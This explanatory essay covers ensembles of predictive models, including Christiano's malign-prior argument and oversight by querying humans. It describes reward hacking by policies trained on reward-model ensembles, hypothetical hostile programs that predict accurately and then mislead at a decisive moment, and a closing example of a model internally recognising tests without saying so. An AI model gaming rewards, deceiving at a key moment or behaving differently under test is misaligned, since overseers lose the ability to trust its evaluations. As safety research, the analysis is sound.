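A Bayesian mixture weights its members by how well they have predicted so far. For two members A and B, the ratio of their weights after n observations is

(weight of A / weight of B) = (prior weight of A / prior weight of B) × Π A(xₖ)/B(xₖ)

where A(xₖ) is the probability that A gave to what actually happened in case k, and Π multiplies the ratios for all n cases. If A and B have always given the same probabilities, every ratio is 1. A designer who starts them at 60 to 40 will find them at 60 to 40 after a million observations.

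Now a new kind of case arrives, and A gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 while B gives it 0.01. The mixture's forecast is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, which reflects only the designer's initial guess. If the answer turns out to be yes, A's share rises above 99 percent, but by then the user has already acted on the forecast.

Inspecting the models in an aggregate might reveal differences between them before new conditions do. No Ariane 4 flight could have shown the difference between the rocket's guidance software and a version with room to store a higher velocity, but a programmer could have seen it by reading one line of code. Neural networks have no such line, so inspecting them may or may not reveal the difference.

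Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a milder version of the problem, in which many models almost agree with the true one and each is wrong at a different step. If 1,000 such rivals start with the same weight as the true model and one is eliminated at each step, the true model's share of the total weight rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent after 500 steps. If half of the remaining rivals failed at every step instead, about one would be left after ten steps. A record becomes informative faster when the members disagree more often, so its length alone doesn't show how informative it is.

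### The malign prior argument

In theory, a mixture could include every possible program. The Solomonoff prior gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. To predict the next observation, one adds up the weights of the programs that have reproduced the data so far. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes two well-known problems: no computer can calculate this prior exactly, and the weights depend on the choice of programming language. Theorists still treat it as an ideal of learning from data because its total error stays within a limit set by the length of the shortest program that describes the data's source.

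In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that programs that serve hostile aims could dominate this mixture. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a fuller version of the argument, roughly as follows.

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, because simple laws can produce complicated worlds.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
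3. Some of these beings work out that people elsewhere base important decisions on the Solomonoff prior, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They pick a place in their universe that a short program can easily point to, and write there the same data that the people elsewhere are observing.
5. The program "simulate this universe and read that place" now predicts correctly and keeps its weight. At an important moment, the beings write something else.

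Such a roundabout program could outweigh a direct one if it is shorter. If the data come from a camera, a direct program has to simulate our physics and then specify where the camera is in the universe, and the location probably takes up most of the program's length. The beings can use whichever place in their own universe is easiest to describe, and they can concentrate on data that matter for somebody's decisions. If this makes their program 20 bits shorter, it gets about a million times the weight.

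The limit on total error may not protect the mixture, because it doesn't control when the errors happen. Any program that misleads the mixture loses weight, but the beings could predict perfectly for years and then use all their influence on one decision. The limit also assumes that some program in the mixture describes the source of the data, which may be false in a world that reacts to an uncomputable predictor's predictions.

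Critics also doubt that the beings could choose among so many possible targets. One answer, from the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, is that the beings would sample civilizations, find the inputs to which those civilizations apply Solomonoff's method, and weigh each target by its likelihood and its value to the beings. This requires the beings to know a great deal about universes they can't observe. They would also need to do all this thinking inside the simulation, so a prior that penalizes long running times as well as long programs might exclude them. Supporters reply that any capable predictor has to favor simple explanations, and that the beings exploit this preference.

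The objection that seems hardest to answer is that nobody can run the ideal predictor. A commenter on Wyeth's post about the argument points out that any real robot would use an approximation, which the argument may not cover. Neth shows why we can't simply assume that an approximation would behave much like the ideal. Theorists usually defend the choice of programming language by saying that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and they answer the objection that the prior can't be computed by pointing to approximations. According to Neth, these two defenses conflict, because the approximations don't always converge.

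Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, now takes the argument more seriously for a different reason. Solomonoff's method does not favor hypotheses in which it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Wyeth considers this a mistake that an attacker might exploit, but still has many reservations about the argument as a whole.

Every step is speculative, and the argument gives little reason to expect such beings in an ensemble of fifteen language models. But its fourth and fifth steps describe a more ordinary problem. Weighting members by past accuracy gives no protection against a member that stops being accurate at a particular moment. This could happen without any hostile aims if the member had learned a rule that works only under the old conditions.

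### Acting only when the leading members agree

Cohen and colleagues propose a way to use a mixture of models without trusting any single one. Their system imitates a person's choices and can leave the choice to her whenever its prediction is uncertain.

1. Weight each model of the person by how well it has predicted her choices so far, and rank the models by weight.
2. Keep a model among the leaders if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
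3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any leading model gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, ask the person.

Suppose three leading models give "approve" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and give the remaining probability to "refuse". The lowest values are 0.7 for "approve" and 0.1 for "refuse", so the system approves with probability 0.7, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2. With members A and B from the earlier example, both lowest values are 0.01, so the system asks 98 percent of the time.

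As long as the true model of the person is among the leaders, the system never takes an action with a higher probability than she would. A bad member can't cause an action that she would never take. It can only trigger a query to her, and it loses weight if her answers contradict its predictions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leaders forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, the bound is 99 percent.

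They also prove that the system asks less and less often, but the guarantee is very weak. For two actions and the same values of w and α, it only limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over all time, to about 5 × 10¹⁹, so the system could ask at every step for longer than anyone would use it.

It did much better in a toy example that used 531,441 models of a travel agent recommending restaurants to three demanding clients. Over 32,768 steps, it asked her an average of 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients requested a recommendation in only about three eighths of the steps, so she still handled roughly 4 percent of requests.

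The toy example included the true model by design. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will often fail in practice. They also acknowledge that they have no general advice on choosing α, because the right value depends on a weight the designer doesn't know. If α is too large, the rule may drop the true model. If it is too small, the rule will keep so many leaders that at least one will nearly always object. The person also has to be available whenever the system asks, which is realistic for a bank that approves loans but not for a car in traffic. With real language models, none of the members is exactly right, and if all the leaders share an error, the rule acts on it without asking anyone.

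### Ensembles under optimization pressure

Reward models offer direct evidence of how much ensembles help under new conditions, because training against a reward model creates such conditions. The training deliberately changes a language model so that its answers score higher, and the answers drift away from those on which people checked the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore holds that a reward model must fit the existing labels and also stay reliable on the new answers that optimization produces. Researchers call it reward hacking when scores rise but the answers don't improve.

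In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three sizes, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. The medium-sized summary models, for example, averaged 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when one model picked the best of several summaries, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice clearly lower than it did, a difference that testing on familiar data hadn't revealed.

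Combining five reward models led to better summaries than using one, as scored by a larger reward model. The summary a system picked scored higher than one from a language model without this optimization 85.3 percent of the time for an average single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining.

However, ensembles didn't stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50 percent, from about 8 percent in the human-rated data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. When they trained a model to write factually accurate summaries, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which reduced the chance of errors but made them less informative. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes high scores, so averaging couldn't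 remove them.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as such an ensemble of n reward models grows, the result of training on it approaches the result of training on the average of infinitely many reward models, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A bigger ensemble solves the problem if that average equals the true reward, but not if every reward model overrates lists by half a point, because the average then overrates them by half a point too.

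Training also magnifies such errors. The usual method rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original model. Under ideal training, overrating an answer by δ multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored answer by e^(δ/λ). If the answer is overrated by half a point, the factor is 2.7 when λ is 0.5 and about 148 when λ is 0.1.

Members from different developers can share errors as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four language models from different families judged a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and the average of their judgments served as the reward. The small model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The small model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

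In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) traced a shared error to a few judgments. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Language models without an answer key judged the answers. An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned nothing. The judges could be too lenient at their default setting, so Yue and Vance also tested stricter settings, including one that accepted only 35 percent of the answers.

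The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, and the model answered 12 of these correctly. One judge gave a 96 percent probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict setting accepted only answers above 98 percent. The other judges gave similar probabilities, so a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers. On questions that weren't in the training data, the two models trained with this vote refused to name 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they could name before training.

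To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. The larger model refused to answer 31 percent of the questions about former capitals that it had known how to answer when none of the twelve were rejected, 85 percent when four were, and 97 percent when all were. Strictness alone therefore explains some of the loss, but most of it comes from a few verdicts on one kind of question. The study covers small models and short factual questions, so the effect may differ in longer answers.

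### What alarms and retests can catch

People who rely on a tested record can reply that systems should be tested repeatedly. By the 3/n rule, if a change in conditions raises the failure rate to 5 percent, about 60 new tests will reveal at least one failure with 95 percent probability. If the rate rises only to 0.1 percent, the same probability requires about 3,000 tests. Retesting therefore finds large problems with few tests and without interpreting the system.

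A few checked answers can prevent the problem. In the experiment with four judges, the researchers also tried giving the small model the correct answer in some of the evaluations where it judged itself. Doing this in 10 percent of cases kept accuracy stable, and 1 percent worked nearly as well. This is strong evidence for outside checks, though answers in school mathematics are easier to verify than much legal advice.

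Another answer is an alarm that goes off when the members disagree. In the 60–40 example, the members gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so a system that compared them could have stopped before anybody acted on the merged forecast, and the user wouldn't have needed to know why they differed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used disagreement in training by discarding answers on which the judges differed widely, and they also gave more weight to confident judges. The resulting model outperformed every single-judge model on a health test and a science test, whereas a plain average of the judges did no better than the best single judge. Because the method combines two changes, the result doesn't show how much the discarding contributed.

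No alarm of this kind can detect an error that all members share, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose three judges all give an answer 8 points. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may have overrated it by 3. In general, we can assume that an answer's quality is higher by any amount and that every judge's error is lower by the same amount, without changing the scores or the disagreement. We therefore need outside information to distinguish the two cases.

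Comparing judges with a single stronger one doesn't reliably show whether they share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the stronger judge, which serves as the reference, looks exactly like an error shared by all the others. They suggest using two references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact check and a separate model. An alarm based on disagreement can also be false, because members may disagree a lot while their errors cancel in the average.

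Monitoring can miss a failure that affects only one kind of case. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with models that refused equally often but whose training included random rejections. The first group refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions and the second 26.6. Accuracy also looked the same, so a dashboard with both figures would have shown nothing unusual even though the strictly judged models no longer gave most of the former capitals.

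Yue and Vance recommend sorting refusals by category of question, which doesn't require looking inside the network. But somebody has to think of former states as a category. A person who read the twelve verdicts would probably notice the pattern, whereas a tester with only the finished model would need luck or a very long list of categories. The knowledge was still in the larger model, which had been trained by single judges at the strict setting. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 95 percent of the former states it had refused.

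Retesting also comes too late when the first failure does the damage, as it did 37 seconds into the flight of Ariane 5. And if a system behaves differently during tests, retesting can't establish how it will behave in ordinary use, however similar the questions look. For example, auditors who had read only Claude Opus 4.6's written output would have missed the cases in which its internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not.
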